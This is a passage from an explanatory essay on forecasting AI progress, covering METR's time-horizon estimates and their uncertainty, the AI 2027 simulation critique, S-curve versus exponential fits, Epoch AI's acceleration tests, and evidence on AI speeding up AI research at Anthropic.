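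The interval widened again for the next model, Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours. Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is much further from the estimate than the lower end because METR had few long tasks and none over 30 hours. METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails in order to locate a 50% horizon, but Opus 4.6 solved most of the long tasks at least some of the time. If a resample leaves out several of the model's failures, the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task, where METR has no results to constrain it.

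More successes on very easy tasks can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks makes the fitted logistic curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

A twelvefold range in the horizon translates into a proportionally smaller range in the success rate. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. If that slope stays fixed, horizons of 5.3 and 66 hours correspond to success rates of 38% and 74% on a 12-hour task.

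### What the bootstrap leaves out

The bootstrap varies the tasks and attempts but keeps the method of analysis fixed. METR tried other reasonable choices for Opus 4.6:

| Choice | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

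Fitting other curves to the relationship between task length and success lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Each of these choices alone leaves the estimate inside the published interval, but two together bring it almost exactly to the lower end. The choices mostly lower the estimate, so there is little reason to expect them to cancel out. Opus 4.6's true horizon is probably more likely to be below 12 hours than above.

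The correction for errors in human times is very uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. To correct for these errors, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to a horizon with no errors. When it added about as much error as the data already contained, the horizon increased by between 0% and 150%.

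The bootstrap also assumes that a new task set would come from the same population as the old one. When METR enlarged its set, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but the interval is for an entirely new draw of tasks. Most of METR's tasks stayed the same, so the estimate should have changed less. METR concludes that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

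### Why models are not independent data points

A line fitted to 12 models rests on fewer than 12 independent pieces of evidence, because models share training methods, data and often a developer. In METR's original study, models tended to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between models.

Some of this dependence makes the slope of the trend more certain, because a task set that is too easy raises every model's horizon and leaves the slope much the same. METR is therefore more confident in its doubling time than in any single horizon. Its original estimate of 207 days had a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, while the horizons of individual models were typically uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

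Other shared causes make the slope less certain. Suppose one new training method lifts the next four releases, from three developers, above the old line. A standard fit treats them as four independent signs of faster progress, although they share one cause. Resampling the models one at a time doesn't fix this, since most resamples would still contain several of the four. A forecaster can instead leave out a whole developer or a whole year of releases and see how much the slope changes. With so few models, this gives only a rough estimate of the uncertainty, but a better one than an interval that counts every release as independent evidence.

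Keeping only record-setting models adds a bias, because a model can set a record by being lucky on the test as well as by being better. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 50%, and each attempts a separate set of 100 tasks. Their best score will average about 58%, compared with about 54% for three models. If developers release more models each year, the record will rise somewhat even without any progress. In log-odds, the gap between 50% and 58% is 0.32, nearly half a generation in the three-generation example. The effect is smaller when all the models take the same test, because much of the luck then affects their scores in the same way.

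Fitting only record-setting releases also hides how irregular progress is, because it excludes every release that did worse than its predecessors. The remaining points lie closer to a line than the full set would, so error bars based on their scatter are too narrow. A simple check is to fit a second line to all serious releases and compare the two slopes.

### Averaging over curves

The simplest way to account for uncertainty about the curve is to give each plausible curve a probability and combine their forecasts. In the three-generation example, a forecaster might give equal weight to ceilings of 60% and 100%. Combining the full ranges for generation 8 gives a 95% range of about 59% to 99%, with most of the probability near the two ends. The average of the two central forecasts, 79%, is a bad summary because neither curve makes that value likely.

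Even if the forecaster gives the lower ceiling only a 10% chance, the 95% range for generation 8 still starts at about 60%, instead of 84%. The forecaster has to set these weights by examining the tasks, as with the ceiling itself.

### Stated percentiles

Some forecasters state percentiles directly, without a formal model. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The longest horizon measured by then was about five hours, so her range covered about 1.6 to 3 further doublings. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because the pace might have increased.

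Percentiles like these can cover all four layers, including process change, which no bootstrap can cover. But nobody but the forecaster can recalculate them or tell how much of the range comes from each layer, so the only real test is whether the forecaster's ranges contain the actual results about as often as they should.

### Simulation and the AI 2027 dispute

In a simulation, the forecaster uses judgement to give each uncertain input a range of values. A computer then draws one value from each range, calculates a result and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the forecast's uncertainty.

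The best-known example is the simulation published with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in April 2025. The simulation estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the simulation extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to the length such a coder would need, and accounted for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

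Many of the inputs were judgements. Of the two main forecasters, one centred their estimate of the required horizon on a month and a half and the other on ten years. They split most of the probability between exponential growth and a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a long critique of the simulation in June 2025. Titotal mainly objected that the elaborate modelling made weakly supported judgements look like rigorous research. In the faster curve, for example, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. With a reduction of 5% the limit would be 90 months, and with 15% it would be 30. The original simulation used exactly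 10% in every run that included this curve, so its smooth spread of dates didn't reflect any uncertainty about one of the numbers that mattered most.

Titotal also found that a more complex version didn't use the trend shown alongside it. The write-up included a logistic curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's machine-learning research tasks, which suggested that scores would match the best human's between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used ranges the forecasters had chosen, one of which extended to 2031.

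In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges several errors. A programming mistake in how the simulation calculated the speed-up from AI research had made the median date nine months too early. One forecaster's median in the simpler version moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the group corrected these errors, fixed problems raised by another critic, and made a few fixes of its own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

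The group still defends the exercise because people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to start a law degree. It argues that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. It compares the scenario to a war game, which can be useful preparation even if it doesn't predict how a war would go. It agrees that many different curves fit METR's data, but now thinks it should have given the faster curve more than its original 45% weight, partly because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

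The group is right that writing a model down is useful. Titotal could find the programming mistake only because the code was public, and a percentile stated without a model can't be checked this way. But the corrections support titotal's point about precision. They moved the median by 27 months without any new evidence about AI, so the original distribution was a poor guide to how wrong the forecast might be. METR's simpler analysis had a similar but smaller problem. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that its intervals had not accounted for, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

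A forecaster can make a simulation more informative by changing one input that was set by judgement at a time and publishing each result. METR reports that in a later model from the AI Futures Project, changing only how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Sarma and colleagues want people outside the organisations concerned to run such checks on every influential forecasting model, as already happens in climate science and economics.

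## Can the data tell lasting growth from a coming plateau?

Past results can refute a plateau predicted at a stated level and date, but they can't show that growth will last, because an S-curve with a high enough ceiling fits early results about as well as endless growth does. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the dispute is about whether the underlying scales, METR's time horizon and the capability index, will plateau. A plateau in those scales would limit success rates too. If the horizon stopped at 200 minutes, a logistic curve with a slope of 1 would give a 40% success rate on five-hour tasks for every later generation.

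### Why early results fix the pace but not the ceiling

Suppose the time horizon *h* follows a logistic curve with ceiling *K*:

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here *t* is the date, *r* is the early growth rate and *m* is the midpoint, when the horizon reaches half its ceiling. The midpoint is also the *inflection point*, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month than it did the month before. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost an exponential:

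h ≈ K · e^(r(t − m))

Early results determine the growth rate *r*, but they can't separate the ceiling *K* from the midpoint *m*. With a doubling time of seven months, raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the midpoint 23 months later leaves the early curve almost unchanged.

The logistic curve falls below the exponential by the share of the ceiling that models have reached. At a horizon of five hours, a curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is 5% below the exponential, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is 0.5% below. METR's estimates for single models are typically uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, which makes them too imprecise to distinguish these curves. The gap reaches a factor of two only when the horizon is half its ceiling, with one doubling left.

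A falling growth rate is an earlier sign of a plateau. In logistic growth, the rate is r(1 − h/K), where r is the initial rate, h is the horizon and K is its ceiling. The doubling time therefore lengthens as the horizon rises, and is twice its original length when the horizon reaches half its ceiling. But estimating a doubling time takes data from several models, and the trend may have changed by the time those are available. METR declines to fit a logistic curve to its horizons because it has seen no slowdown, and small changes in the early data would produce "wildly different asymptotes" (final levels).

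### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve with the smallest squared error in minutes. Its inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. They say METR had ruled out an early plateau because its own sigmoid fit put the inflection far in the future.

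A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the date of that point implies a ceiling. In the METR estimates that Epoch AI lists, the longest time horizons around then were 91 minutes for o3, in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, in July, so this curve should level off at roughly 200 minutes.

Much of the result comes from measuring errors in minutes, which makes Ge and colleagues' sigmoid mostly a fit to the last half-dozen models. A sigmoid with that ceiling and midpoint that passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes gives GPT-4 a horizon of about ten seconds, while METR's estimate is over five minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of more than 30, but the error is only about five minutes, so it barely affects the fit. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, where the same error would be very large.

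They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their model, a system's horizon depends on its base capability and on *reasoning*, its training to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The two multiply:

h = γ₁ · base(d) · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning(d))

base(d) = σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

reasoning(d) = σ(θ₁d + θ₂), or 0 for a model without reasoning

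Here *d* is the release date, and σ turns each component into an S-curve between 0 and 1. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each component contributes, and the other four constants set when and how fast each component rises. As base capability levels off, gains in reasoning can keep the total growing.

Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version for *k* technologies whose midpoints are a time *α* apart. Before the first midpoint the product grows exponentially. Between the first midpoint and the last it is roughly

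f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

where *x* is time. The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, so it falls by one unit for each technology that matures. With three technologies it goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, and then the plateau begins. Growth continues only if someone adds a fourth.

The two-part model, fitted to METR's data, puts the inflection point for base capability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

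| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.4 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.7 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.9 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both splines | 511.8 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.7 | 54 minutes |

These errors are poor evidence for choosing a curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the single sigmoid by minimising the same error the table reports, while METR fitted its exponential to logarithms and the two-part models are fitted to results on individual tasks. Every curve is also scored on the same 15 AI models used to fit it. The two-part sigmoid model has six constants for its trend, compared with two for METR's.

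The paper's abstract says the data do not support exponential growth, even over shorter periods, but the body is more cautious. It treats continued exponential growth as plausible, presents a plateau as an alternative that "similarly merits consideration", and says another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning could keep progress going. The evidence supports only the more cautious version, because fifteen horizons are compatible with both exponential growth and a plateau, and using sigmoids for both of the model's components builds in a plateau.

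### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

A better way to compare curves is to test how well they predict data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four measures: Epoch AI's own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the releases up to a cutoff date and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the results of the next six months. It then added one more release to the fit and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a definite date.

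Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration since 2023. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three measures best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate. The results held up when Epoch AI changed which releases to include.

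On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, which may be why they gained less. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Laboratories have worked hard on both, and a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

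The comparison also doesn't directly test Ge and colleagues' idea, because none of the eight curves levels off. Two of them could have shown a slowdown, as a second line less steep than the first, but none could have been used to estimate a ceiling. Nobody could have used the winning pair of lines to forecast the break, because a line can't be fitted to reasoning models until several of them exist.

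In a related analysis, Epoch AI estimated when its capability index sped up. It took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a single date. Of the 5,000 dates it tried, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. The two lines had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for a single line. AIC penalises extra constants, and a lower score is better. The two lines also fitted better in 90% of resampled datasets. The same method finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

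The size and date of the break are much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The date interval ends three weeks before o1-preview came out, which counts somewhat against reasoning models as the cause of the break.

This may be because the lines are required to meet. If reasoning produced a sudden jump, a line that cannot jump has to start climbing early. The record did jump, from 136.4 for o1-mini, released on the same day as o1-preview, to 142.3 for o1 three months later. Over the next 11 months, up to Gemini 3 Pro, it rose at about 12.7 points a year. That is still faster than 8.3 points a year, but a forecaster who extends the rate of 15.5 is assuming more jumps like the one to o1.

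### What newer models refute

Seven weeks before Ge and colleagues published their 200-minute ceiling, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its plot, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. The interval began at 109 minutes, so this result could not settle the question alone. The result for the next Opus model, 4.6, was decisive, because the interval that Cotra gives for it starts at 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes.

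But the Opus 4.6 result did not settle how fast the horizon was growing. At the old seven-month pace, the horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's level to a little over six hours by Opus 4.6's release, which is also inside the interval.

The two-part model predicts a higher and later plateau. Its curve begins to flatten at the start of July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of just under six hours. At that point, reasoning is about halfway to its final level and base capability has little left to gain, so the horizon can at most roughly double again, to about 12 hours.

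Later results count heavily against this too. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, a warning it would hardly have needed if the leading models were stuck well below that. In November Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which was faster than before, although growth should slow as the horizon nears a ceiling. This evidence is less conclusive than the evidence against the 200-minute ceiling, because METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. That shortage could also make progress appear to level off when it hasn't, since a model has little room to score higher if its predecessor already solved nearly every task.

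Another problem with Epoch AI's two lines is that progress may have sped up again. METR estimates that, on Anthropic's own capability index, the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the comparison period before it (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). That period begins in March 2024, so the new speedup comes on top of the one Epoch AI found. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

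This evidence comes from one developer, and outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the growth in time horizon supports the same conclusion. A 40% acceleration would have shortened a seven-month doubling time to five months, and a doubling time of 3.6 months is about 40% faster than that.

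Some of that may come from changes in the measurement. The tasks that METR added in January 2026 shortened its estimated doubling time without any new progress in the models. METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, leaving out many older ones that were no longer available or would have needed a different scaffold. If a break appears where one version of a task set replaces another, it needs to be checked on models that attempted both versions.

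The uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian found is a less likely explanation. Half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones, so horizons should grow unusually fast while models pass through that range. Because the leading models passed through it from 2023 to late 2024, progress should have appeared to slow down afterwards, but Epoch AI found that it sped up.

None of these results rules out a later plateau. After each new record, a forecaster can raise the ceiling, move the midpoint and fit the past as well as before. The data do, however, set a minimum height for the ceiling. If the growth rate has fallen by less than 25%, the horizon is below a quarter of its ceiling and has at least two doublings left. At 3.6 months each, that is about seven months of growth. Ruling out even a 10% slowdown would take far better data than METR has, and would guarantee little more than three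 doublings, or about a year. These minimums assume a gradual, logistic slowdown. A sudden stop, such as a halt to large training runs, would not show in the data beforehand.

### Choosing between the long series and the recent one

A break in the trend leaves a forecaster with two slopes. Suppose the log-odds of success rose by 0.3 per generation up to generation 4 and by 0.6 after that, reaching −0.9 (a success rate of 29%) at generation 8. The projection for generation 12 depends on what happens to the pace:

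| Assumption | Log-odds | Projected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recent pace continues | 1.50 | 82% |
| One line through all eight generations | 0.81 | 69% |
| The pace returns to 0.3 | 0.30 | 57% |

The single line rises by 0.48 per generation, but these models never improved at that pace. It is already too low at generation 8, where it gives 25% instead of 29%.

Using only recent results avoids this but makes the slope less certain. For evenly spaced results with the same scatter, halving the series makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large. If results typically scatter around the trend by 0.3 log-odds, a line through the last five generations gives a 95% interval of 59% to 93% for generation 12, while a line through all eight gives 53% to 82%. The second interval is narrower only because its calculation assumes that no break occurred. If the recent pace continues,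 the true success rate will be at the upper edge of that second interval.

The recent pace can also be badly misleading. Epoch AI's record score rose by only 0.8 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. A forecaster who extended that year's pace would have projected a score of about 128 for November 2025. The average pace since December 2021, about 10 points a year, would have given 144, and the actual record was 154. The long series was too low, but the recent one would have suggested that progress had almost stopped. (These are retrospective scores, and the early ones are very uncertain.)

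The recent data predicted the time horizon better than the long-run trend did. Cotra set her forecast for 2026 only slightly above the long-run trend, and within two months she thought it looked much too low.

Forecasts that rely on the latest pace can change a lot when that pace changes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their dates within days of METR's estimate for Anthropic. They forecast when an AI will be good enough at research that a company would rather keep it than its human researchers, which is a much broader claim than a success rate. Before the estimate, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought it likely in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 means the pace may have changed only slightly or may have tripled, so a revision this large depends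 heavily on the central estimate.

For the next generation or two, the recent slope is usually the better choice if the break appears on several task sets and remains when any one model is left out. In the example, the recent pace gives 43% for generation 9 and a return to the old pace gives 35%, so choosing the wrong slope produces an error of eight percentage points. By generation 12, the error grows to 25 points. Longer projections should therefore give some weight to both slopes. The long series helps set those weights because it contains earlier changes of pace, including the year when Epoch AI's index barely moved.

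## Will the causes of past gains persist?

Extending a fitted curve assumes whatever drove past gains in success rates will continue at the same combined rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its forecast does not model the drivers of the trend and could miss a slowdown. The main drivers are training compute, better algorithms, reinforcement learning, data and the computing used for each attempt. Some of them cannot keep growing at their recent pace. But AI now does part of the research that produces new models, and that could offset their slowdown or more than offset it.

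### Training compute and algorithms

Developers can increase training compute by spending more or by buying more efficient chips. Spending cannot keep multiplying for long. A $100 million training run would grow to about $100 billion in five years if the developer quadrupled the budget every year. Growing revenue has helped pay for the increases so far. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

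A slowdown in spending matters less if most of the gains come from other sources. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest models, such as Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only most of the models.

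Epoch AI's outside estimate also suggests that algorithms play a large role. According to its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. This estimate of software progress includes all gains that growth in compute doesn't explain, so it probably includes better training data too.

*My picture of the present in AI* suggests algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. In the earlier example of a changing pace, generation 12 would reach 82% if the recent pace continued, but 63% to 73% if only the algorithmic share continued.

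Even that may be optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, developers would lose some of the gains that now count as algorithmic.

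### Why scaling laws do not predict success rates

Scaling laws predict how well a model will predict text, which is different from how often it will complete a research task. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, gives the usual form of the law:

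L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

*N* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and *D* is the amount of training data. *L∞* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate the other constants from past training runs. If α were 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten would halve the second term. The law has held well enough to justify enormous investments, although Williamson notes that there is little theoretical understanding of why it holds.

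Kaplan says that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but models with the same loss can differ greatly by the time developers release them. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists several OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
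| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't affect the loss.

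Loss is also an average over all text, while a research task can depend on a few difficult decisions. Suppose one token in 1,000 determines whether a proof works, and a new model raises the probability of getting such a token right from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002. If a proof depends on 20 such tokens, the success rate rises from practically zero to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A model that gets better at predicting ordinary phrases could reduce its loss by more than this without proving anything new.

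Loss and task performance can also improve at different rates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models that the company had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast. METR's time horizon did not speed up nearly as much. To predict a success rate from a scaling law, a forecaster also needs to know how loss relates to success on the task set, and each change in later training can alter that relationship.

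### Reinforcement learning, data and compute per attempt

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers began using it heavily in 2024 to teach models to reason before answering. Part of the gain came from shifting computing power to a method that had previously received little, which a developer can do only once.

Suppose reinforcement learning takes 2% of a developer's training compute, and the developer increases that amount tenfold each year while total training compute triples. Reinforcement learning's share grows to 7%, 22% and then 74% in three years. In the fourth year, its compute can grow at most about fourfold, even if it takes the entire total, and after that it can only triple each year along with the total. Progress could slow at that point even if spending doesn't fall. Developers rarely publish reinforcement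 learning's share of compute, so outsiders can't tell how close the leading models are to this limit.

Past scores can't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers also began using more computing power per answer and models started writing out long chains of reasoning.

Using more computing per attempt can raise the success rate without any change in the model, as it did when Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets on open Erdős problems. Budgets will stop growing when an attempt costs more than a solution is worth. A forecaster can exclude most of this effect by projecting the success rate at a fixed budget, although that budget would still buy more computing each year as prices fall.

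The scaling law includes a term for data, so if a developer runs out of new text, *D* stops growing and the loss cannot fall below L∞ + B·D^(−β), however large the model becomes. But developers can improve the data they have, and AI systems already help to generate more. Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data: problems whose results can be judged. These are easiest to produce in mathematics and programming, so a shortage could slow progress in other kinds of research first.

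### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI that speeds up AI research could steepen the trend even if the other drivers weaken. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. But more code does not mean proportionally faster progress, because engineering is only one of several inputs. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

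METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct evidence of the effect on progress itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

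METR had unusually broad access. A passage Mowshowitz quotes from the report lists data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and unreleased models' benchmark scores, along with internal forecasts. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025 covers only well-specified tasks, and it varies a lot with the method:

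| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Scores on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The differences affect a projection. Suppose a success rate is 50% and its log-odds have been rising by 0.14 per month, the pace on MLE-bench. A year later, the rate would be 84% if that pace continued, 90% at 1.3 times the pace, 97% at twice the pace and over 99% at three times the pace. These figures assume that the speed-up carries over fully to the task set.

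METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. In the areas of training that matter most, AI could not yet achieve major advances without people, although researchers reported early hints of this.

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report on the grounds that it could help other developers. This evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a forecaster would most want. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety work. METR warns that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that their link to broader abilities is uncertain.

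In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of AI progress. If algorithms had supplied 60% of the old pace and training compute the other 40%, doubling it without faster growth in compute would require 2.7 times as much from algorithms. Cotra uses a range of two to three. In a simple model where labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she suggests about ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. The similarity is a useful consistency check, but staff may be overestimating how much AI helps them.

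Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI deserves less than half of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic would also have had a strong incentive to give its sped-up researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the logarithmic growth, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%. The feedback would then be more expensive to sustain, since extra AI labour would need extra chips to match.

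The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance is the main cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models made a similar jump only in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic was catching up with a method that OpenAI already used, so its doubling does not add to the industry's earlier acceleration. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this, although METR also offers other explanations for the gap.

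But late reinforcement learning can't explain all of the gains in 2026, because pretraining also improved faster. OpenAI's loss began to fall more steeply in February. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November also had a much lower loss than its predecessors. The case that Anthropic sped up is fairly strong, but the claim that AI caused most of the speedup depends on redacted evidence, so the doubling does not prove that each new model will speed up the next.

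### Feedback against diminishing returns

Whether AI feedback keeps steepening the trend depends on how quickly research gets harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, quantify this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, so doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. This feedback accelerates progress only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. If *r* is 2, each takes 29% less time than the last. If *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long, so if the first doubling took six months, the next two would take one year and two years.

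Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing past software progress with growth in the number of researchers. In image recognition, for example, the computing needed to run a system at a given level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving roughly every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every two years, *r* would be 24/15, or 1.6. Based on evidence from several areas, they conclude that *r* is probably above 1.

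That conclusion depends on how much of the past progress was due to researchers. Computing power for experiments was also growing, and some algorithms became useful only because training runs got larger. If computing power stopped growing, the same research effort would achieve less. Davidson thinks the effect of larger training runs is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic gains every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that limited computing power and months-long training runs would slow the feedback, but argue that more efficient experiments and training could overcome both problems.

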